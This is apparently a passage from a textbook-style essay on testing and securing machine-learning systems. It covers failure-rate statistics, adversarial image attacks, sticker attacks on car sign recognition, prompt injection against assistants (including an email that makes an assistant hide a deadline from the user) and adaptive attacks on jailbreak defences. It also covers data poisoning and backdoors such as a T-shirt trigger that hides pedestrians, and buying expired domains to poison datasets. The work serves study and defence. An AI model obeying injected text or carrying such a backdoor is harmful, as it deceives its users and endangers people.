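Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each test, independently of the others. The chance of passing $n$ tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were higher, the system would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 10,000 tests.

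Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication and might take its absence as evidence of safety. The same caution applies to a car's detector. If it processes ten frames a second and misreads 3 in every 10,000, it would fail every five or six minutes.

Stronger claims quickly take too long to test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that, for an observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing has a probability of $t_0/(t_0+t)$ of running for another $t$ hours without failing. It therefore has even odds of lasting as long again. Civil aviation often requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and even odds of surviving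 that long would take a billion hours of failure-free testing, or more than 100,000 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but warns that it can hardly demonstrate such levels of reliability.

All these figures assume that future inputs arise in the same way as the test inputs. A seemingly trivial difference can break that assumption even without an attacker. Ford and colleagues took a classifier trained on noisy images and tested it on severely noisy ones. It identified 57% correctly when the researchers added the noise in the computer's memory, but 10% on the public version of the same test, whose creators had saved the noisy images as compressed JPEG files. People can barely see the difference between the two versions.

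Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. An attacker creates a new environment, which gets worse as the attacker learns. They also cited data from some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. A safety engineer may reasonably leave such a fault alone, since any repair could introduce a worse one. But an attacker who works out what triggers the fault can cause the error deliberately. With a backdoor, the attacker picks a trigger so unusual that ordinary tests are unlikely to include it.

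### Voting over five frames

Engineers often improve an unreliable component by combining several readings. Suppose a detector is wrong on 20% of frames, and the car acts on the majority verdict from five frames. The car then makes a mistake only if at least three frames are wrong. If the errors are independent, the probability is

$$10(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + 5(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 \approx 0.058$$

or about 5.8%. With eleven frames it falls to 1.2%.

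Errors are rarely independent, though. Littlewood and Strigini explain that components tend to fail together because they share an environment, and because an input that makes one version of a program fail is probably hard for the others too. For example, a pedestrian in dark clothes beside a dark hedge is hard to see in every frame. SMIRK's misses seem to cluster in this way. If they were independent, a system that misses 3.4% of images would miss two or more of five consecutive frames about 1.1% of the time, but Borg and colleagues measured 2.3%.

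An altered object can make the errors coincide completely. If a pedestrian wears a pattern that fools the detector in every frame, the vote fails every time:

| How the errors arise | Wrong majority verdicts |
|---|---|
| 20% of frames wrong, independently | 5.8% |
| 20% of scenes wrong, in all five frames at once | 20% |
| One altered object fools every frame | 100% |

Even a pattern that fools the detector in only 70% of frames, independently, would fool the majority vote about 84% of the time. Majority voting reduces errors only when each frame is more likely to be right than wrong. When the attack makes each frame more likely to be wrong, voting increases errors, and adding frames from the same camera would increase them further.

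### How far away the nearest error lies

Random noise and attacks both alter an image slightly, so noise might seem a better stand-in for an attack than ordinary images are. Ford and colleagues worked out how the two are related. They treat an image as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the image, which gives 3,072 dimensions for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ adds a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each number.

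Now suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers is linear, which here means flat, like a wall, and lies at distance $d$ from the original image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the wall can push the image across it. That part is a single Gaussian quantity with standard deviation $\sigma$, so the error rate under noise is $\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. Solving for the distance gives

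$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is about 0.23 from the original image. A typical noisy image is $\sigma\sqrt{3072} \approx 5.5$ away, over twenty times as far. Random noise is spread over thousands of directions, most of them harmless, but an attacker can put the whole change into the direction of the nearest error.

The same formula shows how little an attacker loses when the error rate under noise improves:

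| Error rate under noise | Distance to nearest error | How many times further away a typical noisy image is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 24 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 | 15 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 12 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | 9 |

Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million makes accidental errors 10,000 times rarer, but an attacker has to alter the image only about twice as much to cause one.

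If the boundary is perfectly flat, a noise test does limit the attacker. If 10,000 noisy copies of an image produced no errors, the bound of 3 in 10,000 would put the nearest error at least 0.34 away. But this inference depends on the boundary's shape, and the boundaries of neural networks are not flat. Ford and colleagues therefore also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for any shape. It implies that the median distance from noisy copies of an image to their nearest errors is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, the value for a flat boundary. So a noise test can prove that errors are close by, but proving that they are far away requires further assumptions.

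### Different tools for noise and forgery

Lin and colleagues compare a checksum, which detects noise on a line, with a keyed code, which detects deliberate rewriting. A 32-bit checksum accepts roughly one in four billion randomly scrambled messages, so an engineer could test it on a noisy line for months without seeing it accept a damaged one. Those tests would not show that the checksum is secure, because a forger who recomputes it after changing the message succeeds on the first attempt. A longer checksum would accept fewer randomly scrambled messages, but the forger would still succeed every time.

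Cryptographers call the keyed version a message authentication code. Without the key, a forger facing a 128-bit code can do little better than guess, with a chance of about one in $3\times10^{38}$ per attempt. The evidence for that figure comes from cryptographers who have tried to break the method and from checks that the key has stayed secret. Tests on a noisy line add almost nothing to it. The code also catches accidental damage, because it covers every possible change to the message.

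Machine learning has no tool for checking inputs that works as well as authentication codes do for messages. A receiver can reject a message that lacks a valid code, but a car has to respond to whatever is in the street. An authentication code could stop someone from altering images between the camera and the car's computer. It would not protect against a coat patterned to fool the car's model, because the camera's image of the coat would be genuine and would pass the check.

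### Whether noise tests can stand in for attacks

Ford and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from their work, that researchers who study noise and researchers who study attacks are tackling essentially the same problem. When they compared several image classifiers, the nearest errors their attack program could find mostly lay at about the distance expected if the boundary were flat. Training on noisy images made models somewhat harder to attack, and adversarial training made them better at handling noise. Several published defences that had obstructed the usual attack programs without removing the errors showed no improvement under noise. A noise test would have given their inventors an early warning with little effort.

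This is good evidence that robustness to noise and robustness to attack are related, but the relation is too loose for a test of one to replace a test of the other. In one case, a model classified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as "miniature poodle". If the boundary between the two answers were flat, that rate would put the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246 from the photograph. An attack aimed at any wrong answer found one at 0.024, about ten times closer. Adversarial training made a model for handwritten digits more resistant to small attacks but no better under noise, so a noise test would have given reason to doubt a defence that worked.

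A developer can still use noise tests to reject a claim of security, because an attacker can easily find errors in a model that often fails under mild noise. Passing these tests does not show that a model is secure.

### Defences that attackers defeat

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) proposed training image classifiers to give similar raw scores to an image and an attacked copy of it. It reported the best accuracy under attack at the time on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Other researchers broke the defence within the year. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), Hendrycks and Dietterich argued that being broken was not a decisive reason to discard the defence.

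The tests used short sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame through noise, blur, snow, rotation or a change of scale. Ordinary classifiers were surprisingly erratic. As the scale shifted, one standard model changed its answer from one frame to the next 15.6% of the time. A model trained with the defeated defence changed its answers 41% less often, averaged over the different kinds of change.

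This result is encouraging for safety, but the evidence is indirect because the metric measures only consistency. A classifier that gave the same wrong answer throughout a sequence would get a perfect score, even though consistent errors are worse than scattered ones for a car that classifies objects by voting across frames. Hendrycks and Dietterich still showed that a method that fails as a defence can make a model behave more steadily under ordinary disturbances.

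Qi and colleagues extend the point to language models. Safety training and content filters reduce accidental harm, even though jailbreaks can get around them. An organisation that judged every measure by whether a determined attacker could defeat it might neglect cheap protections that help ordinary users. Even after someone has publicly defeated an assistant's filter, its developers can therefore use a test on ordinary questions to support the claim that the filter makes harmful answers to such questions rarer.

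### Measuring security by attackers' effort

If average failure rates are the wrong measure of security, perhaps a different statistic would work. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, propose replacing time with the effort attackers spend, since a system that nobody attacks could run for years without a breach and still be easy to break into. Effort might include money, working hours, skill and practice on a similar system. If $E$ is the effort needed for the next breach, the counterpart of reliability is

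$$R(e) = P(E > e)$$

the probability that the system withstands an attack of effort $e$. This also covers cases in which time is irrelevant. A bribe takes only a moment to offer, for instance, but a larger one is more likely to succeed.

In the simplest case, every hour of attack has the same small chance of success, so the rule for clean tests would also apply to attack time. If hired attackers worked for 10,000 hours without success, the 95% upper bound would be about 3 breaches per 10,000 hours.

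Littlewood and colleagues doubt that an attacker's chance of success per hour stays constant. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, which lowers the chance over time, but they also learn from failure, which raises it. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of an attacker who guesses passwords at random without repeating any. With a four-digit code, the first guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. After 9,000 failures the next guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance, and after 9,999 it is certain to succeed. Each failed guess makes the next more likely to succeed, whereas a long run of clean safety tests is a reason for confidence. The attacker could also sell the list of failed guesses to someone else.

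The simplest version also treats a thousand attackers who each spend an hour as equivalent to one team that spends a thousand hours. Littlewood and colleagues question this, because attackers may share what they learn or all try the same few ideas. They suspect that security has no fixed operating profile, since attackers sometimes invent methods nobody has thought of. They still defend using probability as a measure of what a particular person has reason to believe. The owner and the attacker know different things about the system, so they can reasonably assign different probabilities to the same breach.

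They treated these as questions that experiments could answer. *On measurement of operational security*, by Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues, describes a pilot study of whether researchers could collect the necessary data. *Towards operational measures of computer security*, by Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995), reports two experiments on how to measure attackers' effort and rewards. Littlewood and colleagues recommended starting with systems that need only modest security, because only those would suffer enough breaches to study.

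An assistant with millions of users might provide enough data to estimate how often it fails in ordinary conversations. Its developers could get evidence more relevant to security by recording how many hours hired testers need to find a jailbreak, and checking whether the number rises after each round of training. That figure would still apply only to those testers and the methods they knew, and once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, other users only need to copy it.

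## Attacks through a model's inputs

Copying a published jailbreak takes almost no effort, but the difficulty of finding one depends on the attacker's goal, knowledge and budget, so a threat model for adversarial inputs has to specify all three. An attacker trying to fool the pedestrian detector might accept any error or might need a particular one, such as labelling a person "lamp post". Researchers call the second case a targeted attack. The attacker may know all the model's weights or see only its final answers. The budget may limit how far each pixel can change, how large a sticker can be, or how many queries the attacker can send before the company closes the account.

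### Many small changes in the same direction

The simplest case is a model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs, every weight $w_i$ is +1 or −1, and the attacker can change each input by at most $\epsilon = 0.01$. To raise the score, the attacker adds 0.01 wherever the weight is +1 and subtracts 0.01 wherever it is −1. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

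$$\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}|w_i| = 0.01\times 10{,}000 = 100$$

If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the changes cancel, and the total shift averages zero with a standard deviation of $0.01\times\sqrt{10{,}000} = 1$. Suppose the model reports a pedestrian whenever the score is above zero, and an image scores 60. Random changes leave the score close to 60, but an attacker who reverses all the chosen signs lowers it to −40. With $n$ inputs, chosen changes shift the score $\sqrt{n}$ times as far as random changes typically do, so the attacker's advantage grows with the size of the image.

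Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this argument to explain why tiny changes fool neural networks, which engineers deliberately build to behave in nearly linear ways because that makes them easier to train. A network has no single weight for each pixel. But anyone who has its weights can calculate the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights, whereas the attacker adjusts the image $x$ and leaves the weights alone:

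$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the true label $y$ with the desired one and subtracts the step to lower the desired label's loss.

For a linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, one such step is exactly the worst possible change of its size, and it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Each pixel changed by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, though people could still read the digits. Photographs need much smaller changes. Goodfellow and colleagues made one well-known classifier label a panda a "gibbon" by changing each colour value by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

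A single large step assumes that the gradient stays the same along the way. Iterated attacks take smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recalculate the gradient after each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big[x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x_t),\,y)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips every value to within $\epsilon$ of its value in the original image. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) attributes the iterated version to Kurakin and colleagues in 2016. Another survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), describes a variant with momentum, which keeps part of the direction of earlier steps.

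### Attacks without the weights

An attacker who stole a model's weights could calculate gradients directly, but other methods don't require the weights. If the model returns numerical scores, the attacker can change an input slightly, see how the score moves, and estimate the gradient from many such queries. If it returns only an answer, trial and error may be enough. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) tested the best available defence against small changes to images of handwritten digits by drawing a line across the images at a random angle. They typically needed only six queries to find an error.

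An attacker can also build an adversarial input against a similar model and try it on the target. Such attacks often transfer because models trained for the same task tend to make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on ordinary images of digits and another partly on adversarial ones. The second network misclassified 19.6% of the adversarial images built against the first, and the first misclassified 40.9% of those built against the second. Transfer is the main way to attack the models in a commercial car, because the manufacturer publishes neither their weights nor their design.

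### Road signs and commercial cars

A printed pattern has to work from different distances and angles and in changing light. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs could consistently fool a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 to find out how general the problem was (*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, 2024). They reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign from a car. They designed the stickers to fool two publicly available detectors, then drove each car past the signs at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons.

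The researchers tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector, three times each. Two combinations, both of which hid the stop sign from the same car, worked every time, and the other 28 never worked. The success rate was therefore 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

An attack that works 60% of the time would still fail three times in a row about 6% of the time, so three runs are too few to rule out that some of the 28 would sometimes succeed. The study also measured whether the car displayed the sign to the driver, not whether the car stopped.

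Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory explains part of the low rate. Three of the four cars, once they had detected a sign, remembered it until they passed its location, even if the researchers had hidden the sign for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are 20 such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability 0.9, independently, it hides the sign throughout only $0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$ of the time. An attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign needs to succeed only once, so under the same assumptions a 10% chance at each moment gives it a $1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$ chance overall.

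A later experiment fits this explanation. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested fake signs on cars from two leading brands, with ten drives for each scenario. In 97% of the drives, the car displayed a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing warning that did not exist. But memory can't be the full explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on it, and the car that missed the stop sign had it. Memory would probably also protect pedestrians less than it protects signs, because a person may have moved since the car last detected them.

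### Whether an attacker would bother

Gilmer and colleagues doubted that much of this research was relevant to security. They found well over fifty papers on defences that assumed the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only slightly, but they could not find a real product whose attackers would be limited in this way. Somebody who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Carmakers have to prepare for missing signs anyway, because the wind blows some of them over.

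In a "test set attack", the attacker leaves the input unaltered and waits for the model to make an ordinary mistake. Many defences against small changes to images make this attack easier because they raise the error rate on unaltered images.

Goodfellow, who also co-wrote this paper, dissents in one section. In his view, the number of errors matters less to security than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them, and use them against many models. With the gradient sign method, an attacker can directly find one such altered image among an enormous number of possible ones.

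The sceptics have the stronger argument on road signs so far, and the 28 failures out of 30 support them. Passers-by are less likely to report a sticker that only machines misread than a knocked-down sign. Gilmer and colleagues accept that such subtlety can help attackers but deny that attackers depend on it. They recommend that researchers start from real attacks, such as cropping or re-filming a pay-per-view boxing match to get it past copyright detectors. Pirates can make obvious changes because their viewers don't mind them. People who attack assistants have even more freedom, because they can write the whole input.

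### Instructions hidden in an email

An assistant receives the company's standing instructions, the user's request, and any emails or web pages it has opened as a single sequence of text. Markers separate the parts, but the same weights process all of them. Prompt injection exploits the fact that nothing in this computation prevents the model from treating a sentence in an email as a command. In *GPT-Red*, a paper from OpenAI, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) distinguish direct injections, which a user types to override the company's instructions, from indirect ones, which a third party plants in material the assistant reads.

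Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One message looks like marketing but contains instructions to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant complies, the summary looks complete and the user misses the deadline. The attacker needs neither the user's password nor a flaw in the mail software.

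That example comes from a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the model perform a harmful action without revealing it in the final reply. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Even the lower figure leaves a risk, because an attacker can keep trying and needs only one attack that works. In about 12,000 attempts, participants found a successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. When the researchers tried those attacks on the other models, 44% to 81% succeeded, depending on the model. Attacks that worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. Dziemian and colleagues note that participants could see the whole conversation before writing their injection, which an ordinary criminal could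 not, and that they did not study attacks over several turns.

Criminals have already attacked AI agents this way. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. This answers part of Gilmer and colleagues' complaint, since exploiting a machine learning error may well be the easiest option for these attackers. It also supports their advice to study attackers who can write whatever they like.

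### Training on attacks

Adversarial training substantially reduces errors under the attacks used in training. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment, it cut a digit classifier's error rate under the gradient sign attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the rate between 86% and 90%. When the adversarially trained model was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

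The method gives no guarantee, even against the kind of change used in training, because a better attack program may find changes that the one used in training missed. It may not help at all against other kinds of change. The defence that Gilmer and colleagues beat with random lines had withstood many attempts to break it with small changes, but it got every image wrong when they altered only the background of the digits, with no limit on how much.

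Adversarial training also costs computation and often ordinary accuracy. A one-step attack on every training image roughly doubles the work, and a ten-step attack multiplies it by about eleven. To judge whether the loss of accuracy is worthwhile, suppose a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by $c$ and raises accuracy under attack by $g$. If attackers supply a share $q$ of all inputs, the defence improves overall accuracy when

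$$q\,g > (1-q)\,c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce such a comparison for adversarial logit pairing, the image defence that other researchers broke within the year. The defence was worth using only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of inputs. That figure was based on the defence's original test results, so the threshold rose once a stronger attack reduced $g$. The share of attacks can also rise, because people attack more often once they know that an attack works.

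### Guarantees within a fixed distance

Certified robustness replaces the search for attacks with a proof that none exists within a stated limit. For the linear model with 10,000 inputs, the same sum as before proves that no change of at most 0.01 per input can move the score by more than 100, so an image that scores above 100 is safe from all such changes. A program can compute similar bounds layer by layer for a neural network, but they widen as they pass through the layers and often become too loose to be useful.

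Randomised smoothing avoids that problem by changing how the system decides. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies every copy, and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning answer has probability $p$ under that noise, the vote cannot change unless an attacker moves the image by more than

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

This is Ford and colleagues' formula for the distance to a flat boundary, but when applied to the vote, it holds for a boundary of any shape. If all 10,000 copies with $\sigma = 0.1$ get the same answer, the guaranteed distance is again about 0.34, with 95% confidence.

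For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, that distance covers a change of 0.006 to every value. It does not cover changing a single colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1, let alone adding a sticker. A car that processed ten frames a second would have to run its model 100,000 times a second to get this guarantee. Stronger noise extends the distance but makes the images harder to recognise. The proof also shows only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. The guarantee is of little use for an assistant, because an attacker who writes an email from scratch isn't making a small change to an existing input.

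### Tests that respond to the defence

Developers often test a defence on a fixed collection of known attacks. Gilmer and colleagues explain that this favours the defender, because any attack method that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. A real attacker can study the defence and look for something it doesn't cover. An adaptive attack does the same, so it tests the property that a security claim is about.

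In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) applied such attacks to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which were originally reported to keep attackers' success rates close to zero. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work. The methods included following gradients, using reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks, and having a language model repeatedly rewrite the most promising attacks. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. They used each defence's own test procedure and checked the successful attacks by hand.

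| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions (3 defences) | Remind the model of its task or tell it to refuse harmful requests | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks (3) | Adjusts the weights on a collection of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Detectors (4) | A separate model flags suspicious text | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
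| Hidden checks (2) | Test whether the text has changed the model's behaviour, in a way the attacker is not supposed to know | One bypassed in every case; 95% for the other |

Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones, which succeeded as little as 1% of the time against defences that used extra instructions and 2% of the time against a model trained to resist injections. Secrecy added little protection to one of the hidden checks, which attackers beat 76% of the time without knowing how it worked and 95% of the time once they knew. On a selection of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

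These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the test procedures differed. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers ample computing power and did not measure the effort each attack took. A defence that takes a week to break could therefore get the same score as one that takes a minute, although the difference would matter to anyone who measures security by attackers' effort. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

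A failed adaptive attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, since the attacker may not have been good enough. To catch this, Gilmer and colleagues suggest checking whether a defence appears to do better against an attacker who knows more. If it does, the test is flawed, because the better-informed attacker could always copy the other.

### Stronger attackers and stronger models in 2026

Nasr and colleagues argue that defences trained on attacks have given meaningful robustness only when they generate new attacks during training, and only against the kinds of attack they generate. OpenAI has since done this on a large scale with GPT-Red, a language model it trained to write prompt injections while other models learned to resist them. GPT-Red can test an attack on its target, read the response and revise the attack. Wallace and colleagues say the training used as much computing power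 as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs.

OpenAI's announcement *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red successfully attacked the older model GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios in a copy of Dziemian and colleagues' competition, compared with 13% for people. The human figure may understate what people can do, because GPT-5.1 was added to that competition late and drew fewer attempts than the other models. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also got a live AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

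OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary abilities. This is a large improvement, and GPT-Red is a much stronger test than a fixed list of attacks. But GPT-Red had finished its own training before GPT-5.6 learned from its attacks, so it was never trained against the improved model. Training a new attacker against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test. Wallace and colleagues plan to keep training stronger attackers and write that robustness "remains far from solved".

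Outside researchers have trouble running such a test. According to *Climbing the Hill* (2026), earlier methods of training an attacker fail against the most advanced models because the attacker has no successes to learn from. The paper names GPT-Red as an exception. When a published attack program fails against a leading model, the program may therefore be too weak, and a better one may still succeed.

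Test methods are improving. *AutoDojo* (2026) automates adaptive attacks by an outsider who sees only the results and must plant one injection that works whatever the user has asked for. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives its attacker up to ten rounds to revise a web page against each defence. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the competition that Dziemian and colleagues described is now held regularly, with rounds up to August 2026.

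### Limits on what a hijacked assistant can do

If some injections will always get through, a developer can limit the damage with ordinary software outside the model. A program might check every action the assistant proposes against a written policy, such as a ban on sending files to addresses taken from incoming emails. Other designs keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses actions. Dziemian and colleagues recommend such measures because the same attacks worked on so many models.

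If the checking program is correct and nothing can bypass it, the assistant cannot carry out a forbidden action, even if an email causes the model to attempt one. No amount of adversarial training can guarantee this. However, the check makes the assistant less useful, because users sometimes want to send a file to a new address. The system can ask them for approval, but people who receive many such requests may stop reading them.

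*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) treats it as an open question whether these limits withstand strong adaptive attacks. It proposes a test in which the attacker knows the policy and can try to forge the labels that record where text came from, or persuade the user to approve a harmful action. The test would count the forbidden actions the assistant takes, the ordinary tasks it still completes, and the times it asks for approval.

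A policy can also permit the action an attacker wants. In Dziemian and colleagues' example, an email assistant marks an email as read and leaves it out of a summary. An email assistant has to be able to do both, so a program that checks actions one at a time would allow them.

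## Attacks through the training data

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the examples a model learns from. This happens earlier than an attack such as hiding instructions in an email, which has to work on the model as its developers trained it.

Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy for NIST sorts poisoning by its goal. Availability poisoning makes a model worse overall. In an early demonstration, researchers filled spam with long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on these messages began to block legitimate email, which might lead its owner to switch it off. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer for a few inputs that the attacker picks, such as one person's loan application. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker doesn't need to control the labels, but slightly alters examples that somebody else labels correctly.

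A backdoor is more flexible because the attacker chooses a trigger and can add it to any input later. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a backdoor into a road sign classifier that made it classify stop signs with a particular sticker as speed limit signs.

Developers usually notice availability poisoning because accuracy falls in ordinary tests. Targeted poisoning and backdoors can leave those results unchanged.

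### A T-shirt that hides its wearer

Ma, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Dangerous Cloak*, made several object detectors overlook anyone wearing a particular blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, which they bought online for about $3.50. They filmed three volunteers in the blue T-shirt and in black and yellow versions of it, split the video into images, and drew a box round every person except whoever was wearing blue. They added about 500 of these images to some 14,000 ordinary ones, so roughly 3% of the training set was poisoned.

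During training, the program compares the boxes the model draws with the boxes in the labels. A box round the person in blue matches no label, so the program treats it as a false alarm and adjusts the weights to make such a box less likely. The labels do include boxes for the people in black and yellow, so the model can't lower its loss by ignoring everyone in a bear T-shirt and has to learn the combination of blue and bear.

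The researchers tested the poisoned detectors on about 11,400 frames of new video showing people who wore the trigger but had not modelled for the poisoned images. One detector, YOLOv4, missed the wearer in an average of 99.4% of frames per video outdoors and 94.7% indoors. It detected wearers again when they turned round and the trigger was out of sight. A car that relied on such a detector would not brake for a pedestrian whose trigger was visible, though it would brake for others.

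On an ordinary test set, the clean version of YOLOv4 scored 89.75 out of 100 for detecting people, and the backdoored version scored 89.86. To see why the score barely moves, let $T$ be the set of images that show the trigger, and suppose the clean model $f$ and the backdoored model $\tilde f$ give the same answers on all other images. Their error rates on inputs drawn from a distribution $P$ can then differ by no more than the share of inputs that show the trigger:

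$$\big|\mathrm{err}_P(\tilde f)-\mathrm{err}_P(f)\big|\le P(T)$$

That share is zero on a test set in which nobody wears the T-shirt. If one street image in a million showed it, a test set the size of SMIRK's (92,592 images) would have about a 9% chance of including one. Missing that pedestrian would raise the miss rate by about 0.001 percentage points.

Checking the labels would be more effective. A reviewer who looked at 100 randomly chosen training images would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one that was poisoned. The reviewer would still have to notice the missing box, and might blame it on a careless annotator.

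### Labels alone often fail

The same poisoned images had much less effect on Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them. It usually missed the wearer in fewer than 5% of frames. Ma and colleagues raised the average miss rate to as much as 94%, but only by changing the training procedure as well as poisoning the images.

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, found the problem to be general. They compared a method that only removes boxes from the labels with one in which the attacker also adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the model recognises an object that carries the trigger. The trigger was a blue square, and they tested the detectors on photographs of real traffic signs:

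| Detector | Signs overlooked: labels changed | Signs overlooked: labels and training loss changed |
|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 14.5% | 59.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.5% | 62.0% |
| DINO | 70.3% | 85.2% |
| YOLOv5 | 35.5% | 65.6% |

Poisoning more of the images helped the first method only when it also lowered the detector's accuracy on ordinary images, which would make the attack easier to notice. These results suggest that a contractor who trains a carmaker's detector poses a greater risk than one who labels its images. Attacks are also improving. *CIS-BA* (2025) uses the spatial relation between objects as a trigger, so no single object reveals the attack, and reports success rates above 98% for attacks that include hiding a person from the detector.

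### What $60 could buy in 2022

Developers of AI assistants rely on many outsiders for training data, because they copy text and images from the web. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an attacker could reliably get material into a dataset collected this way. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. Some of those addresses are on domains that have since expired. Anyone who buys one of these domains can serve a different image to everyone who later downloads the dataset.

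An attacker could have taken over 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 images, by buying $60 worth of domains. With $1,000, the attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of ten datasets. Some published attacks poisoned only about 0.01% of the data, but they assumed that the attacker also controlled the captions, which buying domains does not allow.

Carlini and colleagues also described an attack on Wikipedia. Volunteers typically undo vandalism within minutes, but the official snapshots copied articles in a predictable order. An attacker could edit a page just before it was copied, and the snapshot would keep the edit after volunteers had removed it from the site.

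The researchers warned the maintainers of all ten collections before publishing, and six added a check that would detect a swapped image. The prices are therefore out of date, but developers still train on web pages that strangers can edit.

### 250 documents

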